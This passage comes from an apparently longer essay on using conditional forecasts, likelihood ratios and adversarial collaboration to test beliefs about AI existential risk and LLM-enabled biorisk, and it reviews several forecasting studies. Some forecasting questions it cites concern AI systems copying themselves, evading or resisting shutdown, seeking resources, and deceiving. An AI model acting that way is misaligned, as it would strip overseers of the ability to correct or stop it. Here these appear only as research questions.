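For the forecaster at 25%, the gain is 0.0536 if the event happens and 0.0025 if it does not, using base-10 logarithms as in Rosenberg and colleagues' figures. The value of information is 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025, or about 0.0127. To make this easier to interpret, Rosenberg and colleagues divide it by the value of knowing the answer to the ultimate question for certain, which is the maximum possible. For someone at 25% that maximum is 0.244, so the crux provides about 5% of it.

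A second forecaster in their report starts at 1%, gives a crux event a 20% chance of happening, and would move to 3.37% if it happened and 0.41% if it did not. The value of information is 0.0023, less than a fifth of the first forecaster's, but this crux would still remove about 9.5% of the second forecaster's uncertainty, because someone at 1% has less to remove. The two examples roughly match the best crux of the median participant in the concerned and sceptical groups, respectively.

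A question's value of information depends partly on how likely the crux is, so forecasters who think an event unlikely will also tend to see it as uninformative. Sceptics gave a median 1% chance that evaluators would find AI able to copy itself and evade shutdown, and the question had very little value of information for them. When Rosenberg and colleagues recalculated the figure using the concerned group's probabilities for the event (median 25%) and the sceptics' own conditional forecasts, it rose more than a hundredfold. If the concerned group's probabilities are right, the question is far more informative for the sceptics than their own forecasts imply.

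Value of discrimination measures how much learning the answer is expected to narrow or widen the gap between two people's estimates. Suppose Alice's estimate is a and Bob's is b. Rosenberg and colleagues define their disagreement as what Alice would gain by switching to Bob's estimate if he is right, plus what Bob would gain by switching to hers if she is. This simplifies to

D = (a − b) × (log odds of a − log odds of b)

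and the value of discrimination is

VOD = D today − [P(crux) × D if it happens + P(no crux) × D if it does not]

Alice and Bob usually also disagree about the probability of the crux, so the formula uses the geometric mean of their odds. A positive value means they expect to end up closer together, and a negative value means they expect to end up further apart.

In an example from the report, Alice gives a 99% chance that someone will build artificial general intelligence, and a 60% chance of catastrophe whether or not they do. Bob gives a 1% chance that it will be built. He puts the chance of catastrophe at 60% if it is built and 0.4% if it isn't, for an overall estimate of 1%. Their current disagreement is 0.59 × 2.17 = 1.28. They would agree completely about the risk of catastrophe if it is built, but their disagreement would grow to about 1.53 if it isn't. The geometric mean of their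 odds that it will be built, 99 to 1 and 1 to 99, is 1 to 1, or a 50% chance, so their expected disagreement is half of 1.53, about 0.77. The value of discrimination, which is the expected reduction in disagreement, is about 0.5, or 40% of their current disagreement.

The example also shows how the two measures differ. The question has no value of information for Alice, who would stay at 60% either way, yet it could end her disagreement with Bob. It could also leave them further apart, since a positive value means only that the gap between their estimates shrinks on average.

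### Conditional trees

McCaslin and colleagues developed a way to find good cruxes by interviewing experts. Their conditional trees are diagrams in which each event changes the probability of the final outcome. In their illustration, learning that a person is vaccinated halves the chance that they are infected, for example from 20% to 10%. Then learning that the person has been exposed to the disease multiplies that chance by 3.5, to 35%.

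The team interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100, then suggested events that would raise the estimate a great deal and had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, often 2030. They chose the best event, described it in more detail and gave a new estimate assuming it had happened. The interviewer then repeated the exercise for later dates.

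Question writers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions with precise criteria. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, which helped the team choose a smaller set for longer study. McCaslin and colleagues then compared 13 of the questions with ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 had a higher value of information than every platform question. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms (p = 0.025).

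The best question overall was about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response. It scored 6.3% of the maximum on average, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question. Another high-scoring question was whether AI systems would, for example, freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year.

The comparison probably overstates the method's advantage. The same eight people helped to select the questions and then rated them, and all eight thought extinction less than 1% likely. Platform users also choose questions for reasons other than their bearing on extinction. The interviews also had flaws. Experts tended to propose dramatic, improbable events, and the interviewers later regretted not asking how likely each event was, because an update rule is incomplete without that probability. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that the process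 was laborious and suggest shorter interviews with fewer questions.

A crux that one expert proposes may mean little to another. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests using the structure of someone else's model with one's own probabilities. This would at least show whether two people disagree about how likely an event is or about what it would imply.

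### Hypothetical results in the METR pilot

METR, which evaluates AI systems, tried conditional forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute in a pilot published in August 2025. Eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would speed up threefold, meaning that some two-year period before 2029 would contain as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. Progress here means growth in "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms.

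The experts' median estimate was 20% and the superforecasters' 8%. Participants then supposed that AI systems had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median barely changed, to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%, which cut the gap from 12 percentage points to 2.5. The superforecasters' change corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2.5 to 1 in favour of acceleration.

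A forecaster who says how much a result would raise their estimate also commits to lowering it if the result doesn't happen. A superforecaster who would go from 8% to 18% if it happened, and who gives it a 20% chance, must go down to 5.5% if it doesn't. Organisers who ask only about the alarming result should calculate the lower estimate and ask the forecaster whether they accept it, since they may not have realised that their answer implied it.

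Both groups agreed that they would learn little if AI exceeded human scores on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, because many participants already expected this by 2027. One participant also thought developers would end up training for the test, even unintentionally, so a high score might not reflect broader skill.

The pilot did less to narrow disagreement about consequences. Participants estimated the chances of four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a doubling of world energy consumption within a year. The superforecasters' median estimates were below 0.5% for every event, while the experts' were above 18%. When asked to suppose a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions, but the gap remained. Experts generally took threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence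 had arrived, while superforecasters were divided on this, so participants were not all considering the same scenario. METR calls the results only suggestive because the sample was small and individual answers sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude.

### Forms an update rule can take

Conditional forecasts are the easiest rules to collect, but they go out of date when the forecaster's estimate changes for some other reason. Suppose the forecaster at 25% hears unrelated good news and drops to 15% before the crux resolves. If the crux event then doesn't happen, the old rule still requires 29.7%, nearly double the current estimate, even though the forecaster expected that outcome.

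Recording likelihood ratios avoids this. The ratio of 1.27 raises an estimate of 15% to about 18%, and the ratio of 0.20 for the event itself lowers it to about 3%. However, ratios are harder to judge directly, because a forecaster has to imagine that a catastrophe will occur by 2100 and estimate how often a laboratory would see a given result decades earlier. Organisers can instead ask for conditional forecasts and let the forecaster correct the ratios calculated from them.

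A forecaster can also set a threshold, such as promising to move their estimate to at least 15% if AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects. Thresholds suit improbable events that would matter a great deal. Rosenberg and colleagues found that sceptics would raise their estimate from 0.1% to a median of 1.3% after two AI-caused disasters, the second larger than the first. The sceptics gave these disasters only a 0.2% chance of happening by 2030, so the scenario had almost no value of information. The planned update may still be worth recording, because a forecaster who has promised it would find it harder to call the disasters irrelevant afterwards.

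But a forecaster who sets a threshold can still ignore a near miss. The threshold can also let alarming results raise the estimate without their absence ever lowering it. If an event has a substantial chance of happening by a deadline, the forecaster needs to state in advance how the estimate will change if the deadline passes without it.

Organisers can remove the forecaster's discretion by using a formula to apply the recorded ratios. This prevents anyone from reinterpreting a result after seeing it, but a simple formula treats every result as independent and so counts overlapping evidence twice. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that it did not ask participants how the cruxes in its 2023 project were correlated, so it cannot tell how participants would respond to several cruxes at once.

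McCaslin and colleagues addressed this by asking superforecasters about all sixteen combinations of yes and no for four cruxes. This approach soon becomes impractical as cruxes are added, since ten would have 1,024 combinations. For most exercises, a formula is more useful as a check on judgement than as a replacement for it. The organiser can compare the formula's result with the forecaster's new estimate and ask the forecaster to explain the difference.

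### Objections

A forecaster's wishes may shape the rule they set for updating. Someone who hopes that AI is safe might promise to respond strongly to good news and weakly to bad. Coherence limits this, because the current estimate must equal the average of the possible later estimates, weighted by the probability of each result. Suppose a forecaster who puts the risk at 10% plans to lower it to 5% if a model passes a safety test, but to raise it only to 11% if the model fails. This is coherent only if they give failure an 83% chance. If they give failure a 20% chance, a fall to 5% on a pass requires a rise to 30% on a fail. The forecaster can therefore hide the bias only by distorting the probability they give to failure, and organisers can score that forecast once the test is over.

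A forecaster could still declare every test uninformative and stay at 10% throughout. This is coherent, but the forecaster cannot consistently treat a pass as reassuring, and recording zero value of information for every test makes the position obvious. The organiser can then ask what evidence would change the forecaster's mind. If the answer is "nothing before 2100", the organiser has at least learned that new results will not settle the dispute.

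**Other news will arrive before the crux resolves.** Likelihood ratios deal with news that is unrelated to the crux, but some news changes how much the crux's answer should shift the estimate. Forecasters can revise their rules to reflect such news. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), for example, is a public question series that invites forecasts on human extinction from AI under each answer to four of McCaslin and colleagues' cruxes. But someone who hears a rumour of the result can rewrite the rule to suit it, so organisers should close revisions before the result can leak and keep earlier versions of the rules.

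Conditional forecasts also include more than the effect of the event itself. New AI regulation might reduce the risk, but its passage might also be a sign that AI had become alarming enough to force governments to act. Participants could read Rosenberg and colleagues' question as covering either the effect of the event alone or everything its occurrence would imply. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most chose the second reading. The coherence equation requires that reading, so organisers should state it in the question. If regulation then passes for reasons other than alarm about AI, the forecaster may legitimately depart from the rule, but should have to explain why.

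**The result may be ambiguous.** When forecasters are asked whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried one may picture a system defying governments, while a sceptic may picture a harmless glitch that technically meets the criteria. Their rules for updating would then differ even if they would respond identically to the same event. Organisers can reduce this problem by setting precise criteria, naming a judge, and asking for separate estimates for a clear result and a marginal one.

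However, making a question more precise can make it less relevant. Both groups in the 2023 project thought it mattered whether AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and avoid shutdown. But one precise version of the question, which required four peer-reviewed demonstrations by 2030, had no value of information for the median member of either group. One participant thought such demonstrations were too easy to produce. Another objected that the answer would depend entirely on who was judging.

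**Forecasters may not know how they would respond to new evidence.** The concerned participants in that project considered the pair of escalating disasters twice. When they spent no more than ten minutes on the question, their median estimate of catastrophe if the disasters happened was 37%. When they were asked to spend at least an hour, it was 17%, which was below their overall estimate, so the disasters had gone from raising their estimate to lowering it. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%. If a forecaster breaks a rule written in ten minutes, that is therefore poor evidence of bias. Organisers would do better to collect a few considered rules than dozens of quick ones, and to ask for each a second time before treating it as a commitment.

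**Rules set in advance can't cover evidence that nobody foresaw.** Rosenberg and colleagues' participants partly addressed this by asking whether people they trusted would change their minds. The concerned group gave a 20% chance that at least three of five named safety researchers would halve their estimates of catastrophe by 2030. If that happened, the group's median estimate would fall to 6%. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants assumed that only important new evidence could have persuaded these researchers, and were not simply deferring to them.

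Asking participants how they would update if colleagues they trust changed their minds can cover a discovery that no organiser thought to ask about. It does less to limit motivated updating, because trusted colleagues often share the same hopes and may misread the evidence in the same way. The median sceptic would not have changed their estimate at all if the safety researchers had changed their minds. If evidence arrives that no rule covers, an organiser can ask participants to write down a likelihood ratio immediately, before they discuss it. Participants will already know whether the news should raise or lower their estimate, so these ratios are less trustworthy than those recorded in advance, and the organiser should report the resulting revisions separately.

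## Whether forecasters make the updates they promised

When a forecaster departs from a recorded rule, an organiser needs to know whether that is unusual, because people might generally fall short of their own rules, even on questions where they have nothing to gain. Researchers have compared expected and actual revisions among political experts and among psychologists, and the results appear to conflict. Two recent studies of AI and biological risk provide some of the numbers needed for a similar comparison.

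### Political experts after a failed forecast

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years asking experts to forecast political and economic events, and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years' experience in their field. In part of the research, he checked whether they changed their minds as much as their earlier answers implied they should. His chapter *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* describes how he tracked experts' reactions in real time as events seemed to confirm or contradict their conditional forecasts.

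The required change was calculated with Bayes' rule from probabilities these experts had given earlier, though they had not promised a particular revision. Suppose an expert is 80% sure that a government is stable. She gives it a 10% chance of falling within two years if it is stable and a 70% chance if it is not. If the government then falls, the likelihood ratio is 7 to 1 against her view, which turns her odds of 4 to 1 into 4 to 7. Her confidence should drop from 80% to about 36%.

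Collins's book review *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* reports that when a result surprised experts, how much of the required change they made depended on their style of thinking. "Hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, made about 19% of the change. "Foxes", who piece together many smaller and sometimes conflicting ideas, made about 59%. In the example, a fox would end up at about 54% and a hedgehog at about 72%. In some exercises, hedgehogs became more confident in the view that had just failed.

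Both percentages describe reactions to an unexpected result. Someone who also underreacts when a forecast comes true is merely conservative, so these figures alone don't establish motivated updating. The excuses are more suggestive. According to Collins and to a summary of the book by CXO Advisory, an investment research firm, experts whose forecasts had failed made these claims:

- The event they predicted had nearly happened.
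- They were right about the event and wrong only about the timing.
- They had been unlucky.
- They had made the right mistake, because it was better to be safe than sorry.
- The questions covered too short a period to reveal the long-term trend.

Some of these excuses can be valid. If a coup fails only because one regiment changes sides, an observer does learn that the government is weak. But as Collins notes, almost nobody made the same allowance for rivals who had predicted something that didn't happen. Bad luck is a poor excuse because Bayes' rule already allows for it. The expert in the example gave the government a 10% chance of falling even if she was right, so her confidence should drop to 36% rather than to zero. And the hedgehogs held such varied ideologies that only a few of them could be right about long-term trends.

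Many experts also remembered giving the actual outcome a higher probability than they had. A person who believes she expected an event sees no reason to revise her opinion, so an organiser has to keep the original answers and show them to her.

Few of the experts considered, unprompted, how likely an event would be if their own view was wrong. The likelihood ratio can't be calculated without that number, so an organiser should ask for it directly. But asking for too many conditional probabilities can backfire. Tetlock had some experts divide the question of whether Canada would break up into many detailed scenarios, combining election results, referendum results and economic conditions. Each expert's probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 158%. Foxes did worst, averaging 209%. After everyone adjusted their numbers to add up to 100%, the foxes' forecasts were no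 more accurate than the hedgehogs'.

Careless survey answers are another, more innocent explanation for some of the shortfall. Collins points out that the experts had little at stake in the survey and probably answered many questions off the top of their heads. If an expert was careless about the probabilities, the revision calculated from them may not have reflected what she thought the event would show.

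### Psychologists before and after replication studies

A more direct comparison requires people to state the revision themselves. *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (McDiarmid, 2021) analysed answers from 1,096 psychologists about published findings that other researchers were about to retest with much larger samples.

Each participant read summaries of three findings and estimated the size of each effect. They also gave the probability that the true effect was more than trivial, meaning that the groups differed by more than a tenth of a standard deviation. Some participants, chosen at random, then read the plan for the replication study and predicted how each of six possible results would change their beliefs. These results ranged from a small effect in the opposite direction to a very large one in the expected direction.

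Between a year and 18 months later, all the participants read the real results and gave new estimates. McDiarmid reminded them of the original findings but not of their own earlier answers, which made it harder for them to match a prediction by repeating it. When the real result fell between two of the hypothetical ones, he used a value between the two predictions.

He also calculated the update that Bayes' rule required. In his illustration, a participant's best guess is an effect of 0.25 standard deviations, and she is 85% sure that the effect is more than trivial. A bell curve centred on 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.145 matches these answers. The replication then finds an effect of 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05. The model averages the two estimates, weighting each by its precision, which is one divided by the square of its standard deviation or standard error. The replication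 is much more precise, so it gets about 89% of the weight. The combined estimate is 0.07, and the probability of a more than trivial effect falls from 85% to 27%.

McDiarmid separated the cases in which confidence in an effect should have fallen under the model from those in which it should have risen. The table gives the average probability that the effect was more than trivial.

| Direction the evidence favoured | Before | Predicted | Actual | Bayesian model |
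|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less confidence | 63% | 31% | 28% | 5% |
| More confidence | 68% | 70% | 80% | 97% |

McDiarmid had expected participants to revise their confidence less than they predicted, but their average revisions exceeded their predictions by three percentage points when the evidence was against an effect and by ten when it was in favour. UC Merced (2021), announcing the version published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, reports that psychologists predicted the extent of their revisions accurately, which is a fair description of the first result but less so of the second. The real summaries, with their large samples and narrow margins of error, may have been more persuasive than a bare hypothetical number.

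Participants updated less than the Bayesian model required, making about 60% of the required drop in confidence and 41% of the required rise. These shares are approximate because McDiarmid could not calculate a Bayesian answer for every participant. The model also assumes that a replication tests exactly the same effect as the original study, so a psychologist who thinks the two differ importantly should update less. But participants who rated a replication as high quality, with only minor differences from the original, still lowered their confidence only to 17% on average, when the model required 4%.

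The assumption of a bell curve doesn't easily explain the gap either. The participants' revisions would be correct only if their initial beliefs had been much firmer than their answers suggested, with curves about 2.75 times narrower.

McDiarmid found little evidence that participants' wishes caused the shortfall. Participants had rated, on a five-point scale, how much they wanted each finding to hold up. Among people who began equally confident, each additional point on that scale was associated with about two percentage points more confidence after unfavourable evidence. Motivated updating would produce this pattern, but the effect is small and only just statistically significant. Participants who had been confident in a finding also did not clearly become more critical of a replication's methods after an unwelcome result. Those who considered themselves experts on bias updated no better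 than anyone else, while those who scored higher for intellectual humility updated slightly more.

Psychologists may be more likely than other people to update as they should in a study like this one, since many could have guessed that it was about changing one's mind. About a quarter of the original 1,820 participants also did not return for the second stage, and those who did may have been more conscientious.

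### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Tetlock's experts look stubborn and McDiarmid's psychologists look reliable partly because the two studies used different standards. Tetlock compared people's updates with Bayes' rule, while McDiarmid also compared them with people's own predictions, which were already too cautious. The psychologists look better only by that second standard. By Bayes' rule, they made about the same share of the required drop in confidence as Tetlock's foxes.

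Tetlock and McDiarmid also calculated the Bayesian updates differently. Tetlock derived the strength of the evidence from the experts' own answers, so the experts were failing to follow their own numbers. McDiarmid derived it from the replication data, so a participant could disagree with the model just by trusting the data less.

The situations also differed in ways that could affect how people responded. The political experts had seen their own forecasts fail, while the psychologists were mostly judging other people's research. A replication study follows a published plan and produces a number, which makes it harder to claim that the result almost came out differently. The psychologists had also considered specific results in advance, whereas a political expert might never have worked out what his probabilities implied. Nobody has varied these features one at a time, so it is unclear which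 matters most.

An AI risk question about a clearly specified test, with possible results stated in advance, resembles McDiarmid's study. Tetlock's study is closer to an argument about whether events have borne out a well-known commentator's warning about the next decade. Organisers can choose questions of the first type, but they can't remove a participant's public reputation.

An organiser who checks only whether forecasters kept their promises could also miss that the promised updates were too small. A forecaster who plans to make 60% of the appropriate revision, and then does so, will pass this check.

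### An alarming result on a virology test

In 2025, experts on biological risk gave conditional forecasts about an AI capability that arrived much sooner than they expected. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Participants estimated the risk that, in 2028, humans would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people.

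The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a language model could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments. This corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 5 to 1. An expert with both estimates could coherently give no more than a 20% chance that a model would match the best team by early 2026, the date in the question. This is consistent with the median respondent's view that it would not happen until after 2030.

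Because the experts considered this test so important, Williams and colleagues gave it to virologists and compared their scores with those of existing models. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, reports that OpenAI's o3 model had reached the threshold as of April 2025, within months of the survey and at least five years ahead of the median forecast. The institute thinks models had probably also met the study's threshold for long written answers about biological threats.

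At that point, the median expert's conditional forecast implied an estimate of about 1.5%. The institute's summary includes no second round of estimates from the same experts, so readers can't tell whether they moved to 1.5%, stayed at 0.3%, or decided that the test mattered less than they had thought.

Some time after August 2025, the institute surveyed another panel of 77 forecasters for its study of a laboratory trial. Their median estimate of a similar risk for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the question was slightly broader because it included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage without killing 100,000 people. The median would probably have been higher if people in the field had revised their estimates as the 2025 experts said they would.

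But this is weak evidence that anyone broke a promise. The second panel had a different mix of members, who may never have agreed that the virology test mattered. People could also have had good reasons to change their rules. The 2025 experts put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if, in addition, AI companies prevented users from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. An expert who became more hopeful about such measures could reasonably have settled below 1.5%. To tell whether this was the real reason or an excuse, an organiser would need estimates with and without these measures, recorded before the model passed the test.

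### A reassuring result from a laboratory trial

The later panel considered a trial of whether AI helps beginners do practical laboratory work, which tests of virology knowledge can't establish. Active Site, a nonprofit organisation, randomly assigned 153 novices to work with the internet alone or with the internet and several mid-2025 language models. Over eight weeks, they attempted three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. They received the materials but little instruction. In the internet-only group, 6.6% completed all three tasks, compared with 5.2% of those who also had language models. The difference was not statistically significant.

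In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before and after the results came out.

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

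The median biosecurity expert fell between the superforecasters and the virologists. Parry and colleagues caution that the differences between groups are uncertain, and none of the differences they tested was significant at the 5% level. Still, the result was clearly more reassuring than the panel as a whole had expected.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, having learned the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 to 1 against such an outbreak. Parry and colleagues write that most forecasters revised their estimates down slightly, but by their own count only 40% did.

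Forecasters who left their estimates unchanged may have been right to do so, or they may have broken a promise. Consider a forecaster whose estimate was 0.3%, who gave the trial a 30% chance of finding a large benefit from AI and would have raised the estimate to 0.7% if it had. When the trial found no large benefit, that forecaster was committed to lowering the estimate to about 0.13%. Another forecaster who had expected this result, or who considered the trial irrelevant, would be right not to change their estimate.

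Active Site wanted the first survey to record how different results would change forecasters' views of biological risk, so the organisers had planned for a comparison between intended and actual revisions. Parry and colleagues report group medians and how many people moved in each direction, but do not make that comparison for each person.

The medians for hypothetical results are a poor substitute, because they assume the trial is repeated in 2026 with newer models. If 25% of novices with language models succeeded in the repeat, compared with 5% of those without, the median risk estimate would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the novices succeeded, it would be 1.3%. Forecasters evidently thought this kind of trial was relevant to the danger, which makes it harder for them to dismiss an unwelcome result from the next one.

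The real result lowered forecasters' expectations of novices' skills more than their estimates of an outbreak. They were not necessarily protecting an opinion about the risk, because an attacker might be a trained biologist, and models in 2028 will be better than those in the trial. After learning the results, the median forecaster still expected success with language models to rise to 7% in a 2026 repeat of the trial and 11% in a 2030 repeat.

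The trial's results should have been least surprising to the 15 people who had forecast it most accurately. Six of them lowered their risk estimate, eight left it unchanged and one raised it. Their median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%, at least as large a proportional drop as the full panel's. If surprise at the results were driving the change, one would expect a smaller drop in this group, but with only 15 people the pattern could be due to chance.

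Another possible cause is that participants had seen one another's forecasts by the second survey. In the first survey, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Parry and colleagues report much narrower ranges in the second survey's answers to the hypothetical questions, and suggest that both the trial results and the forecasts of others built consensus. The two influences can't be separated, because participants encountered both before answering again. In the Cybench pilot, discussion alone drew members of each group together while the two groups moved further apart. Organisers could measure each influence if forecasters gave one new estimate after seeing the result and another after seeing one another's forecasts.

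### Did alarming and reassuring results count equally?

The virology test and the laboratory trial support opposite conclusions about how forecasters treat good and bad news, depending on which numbers are compared. Experts said that a model passing the virology test would multiply their odds of an epidemic by about five, while the reassuring trial result divided a later panel's odds by only 1.5. This suggests that forecasters gave more weight to bad news. But the later panel's starting estimate was 0.3% even though a model had already passed the virology test, which suggests that forecasters ignored the bad news and accepted the good.

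Neither conclusion is sound, because one group of people said they would make the fivefold change in a hypothetical case, and a different group made the 1.5-fold change after a real event. The evidence also differed in kind and probably in strength. A written test shows that a model has knowledge that could help someone in a laboratory, while the trial measured whether novices could use that help. A forecaster might reasonably give the trial more weight for that reason, or less weight because its models would soon be out of date.

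A fair comparison would follow the same people through both kinds of result and record a likelihood ratio for each beforehand. McDiarmid's study comes closest, because psychologists from one panel responded to evidence in both directions. They made a larger share of the required change when a replication counted against an effect than when it supported one. This also holds in log odds, where the averages imply shares of roughly 43% for evidence against an effect and 22% for evidence supporting one.

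We would expect the opposite asymmetry from people defending published findings they had initially believed. Nor does the asymmetry have to reflect a wish to see those findings fail, because many psychologists may have underestimated how strongly a large study can confirm a small effect, especially one smaller than the original study had reported. The participants' predictions fit this explanation, since they expected supportive results to raise their confidence by only two percentage points.

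## Adversarial collaboration and what it achieved on AI risk

Forecasters who write an update rule alone can choose tests that are unlikely to count against their view. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design the test together, so each side has a say in which evidence matters. Psychologists and economists developed the method for disputes about experiments, and the Forecasting Research Institute has since tried it on the question of whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe.

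### How opponents agree on a test

Researchers practiced adversarial collaboration before it had that name. In 1988, Latham and Erez published experiments they had designed together to settle a dispute about goal setting. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman used the term in the title of a 2001 paper, for which Mellers arbitrated between the other two. Hertwig and Kahneman disagreed about why people sometimes judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone, and about whether this error disappears when a question asks for a number of people rather than a probability.

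Projects differ in detail, but a full collaboration has five steps:

1. Each side restates the other's view in terms the other accepts as fair.
2. The two sides agree on a test, including what to measure and how to analyse it.
3. Each side records what it predicts and which results would change its mind.
4. A neutral moderator settles disputes about the design, and often analyses the data.
5. Both sides publish the result together, whichever side it favours.

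Someone who dislikes the result of an ordinary study can say it measured the wrong thing, or that the researchers chose an analysis to suit themselves. An adversary who approved the measure and the analysis in advance has to explain why they didn't object earlier. The agreement also limits self-deception during the work, because each side must justify its choices to someone who hopes for a different answer.

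Two forecasters can agree on how to interpret a test and still disagree after seeing the result. Suppose one puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and the other at 20%, and they agree that an alarming result would have a likelihood ratio of 3 and a reassuring one a ratio of one half. An alarming result should move them to about 3% and 43%, widening the gap from 19 percentage points to 40. A reassuring result should move them to about 0.5% and 11%, narrowing the gap to less than 11 points. In log odds, the gap stays the same in both cases. An organiser who wants to limit motivated updating should therefore check whether both forecasters made the revisions they had agreed to, rather than whether they converged.

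### What participants say about it

Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 projects, three of whom had served as arbiters. Most found the work harder than an ordinary project, because agreeing on methods took so long. Open conflict was rare, and most thought the resulting research was better than their other work. Twenty-seven said they would do it again, although nine of those would first want the right opponent or question.

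The scholars gave practical reasons for these good results. They recommended written agreements before the project starts, which one scholar called "almost" a contract, and an arbiter whom both sides trust. Arbiters sometimes paused a heated meeting or negotiated with each side in a separate email thread. One arbiter hid the experimental conditions from herself until she had analysed the data and written up the results.

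The scholars' answers about changing their minds are less encouraging. About 34% reported that they or their adversary had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave answers that Isch and colleagues classed as complicated. Many of this last group said that each theory held in different circumstances. Five scholars complained that their adversary had not changed their views enough, and none said that the results favoured the adversary's view over their own.

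Results that favour one side must count against the other, so some scholars should have reported a loss if everyone had judged the results impartially. Isch and colleagues acknowledge that motivated reasoning may survive even in these controlled conditions. Selection could also explain the lack of reported losses, because people whose theories did badly may have ignored the survey. Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people, and none of those who replied had abandoned a collaboration. The survey also relied on scholars' recollections instead of measuring their beliefs before and after each project.

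### A collaboration about political rigidity

One recent adversarial collaboration examined people's willingness to update their beliefs. Political psychologists disagree about whether conservatives are more rigid than liberals, the two are equally rigid, or people at both extremes are more rigid than moderates. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) brought together researchers who had published work supporting each position.

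The adversaries began by listing 44 ways in which earlier studies had measured rigidity. Each adversary rated every measure independently, and the group discarded any that someone considered flawed, biased or irrelevant. The only measure left was how far people change a belief after reading evidence. The group then used a preliminary survey of 2,012 people to find statements that were balanced between left and right, and sources that both sides trusted about equally. One pair of statements was that the national economy does better under Democratic presidents and that state economies do better under Republican governors.

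Across the two main studies, 6,181 Americans rated the accuracy of such statements from 0 to 100, read evidence supporting them, and rated them again. A moderator who had taken no part in designing the studies analysed the data. In the first study, liberals moved an average of 20.4 points towards the evidence and conservatives 17.7. In the second, the figures were 14.7 and 12.8. People with more extreme politics also moved slightly less than moderates. When Bowes and colleagues combined the studies, a one-standard-deviation increase in extremism corresponded to a change 1.0 to 1.5 points smaller.

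The adversaries agreed on the size and direction of these effects, but not on what they implied. Bowes and colleagues note that some scholars will see evidence that conservatives are more rigid, because the differences ran in that direction in both studies. Because the differences were so small, others will see evidence that the two sides are equally rigid. The collaboration ended arguments about the measure, but each side could still interpret the outcome in its own way because the team had deliberately not decided in advance how large an effect would have to be to matter.

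Opponents in a dispute about AI risk need to agree on a test and also record in advance how each possible result would change their estimates. Otherwise, a sceptic and a worried researcher who approve an experiment on AI deception can both later claim that a modest amount of deception supports their view.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was an earlier attempt to get people who disagreed about AI to persuade one another. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, including superforecasters and specialists in particular risks. Participants first made forecasts alone and then worked in teams, with incentives to share persuasive arguments. The organisers chose the questions themselves, so the tournament was not a full adversarial collaboration, in which the opposing sides design the test together.

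The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. For AI catastrophes, including those short of extinction, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Experts also gave higher estimates than superforecasters for other threats, such as nuclear war and engineered diseases, but the difference was much larger for AI. The two groups often agreed about AI developments over the next few years, but months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between their long-range estimates.

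Critics offered several explanations. One participant wrote that discussion within teams had declined during the tournament. Another said they had noticed no one with substantial machine learning expertise. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants were new to the arguments about extinction and could not absorb them in a couple of months while also working on a dozen other questions. The institute designed its next project partly to test these objections.

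### The 2023 project

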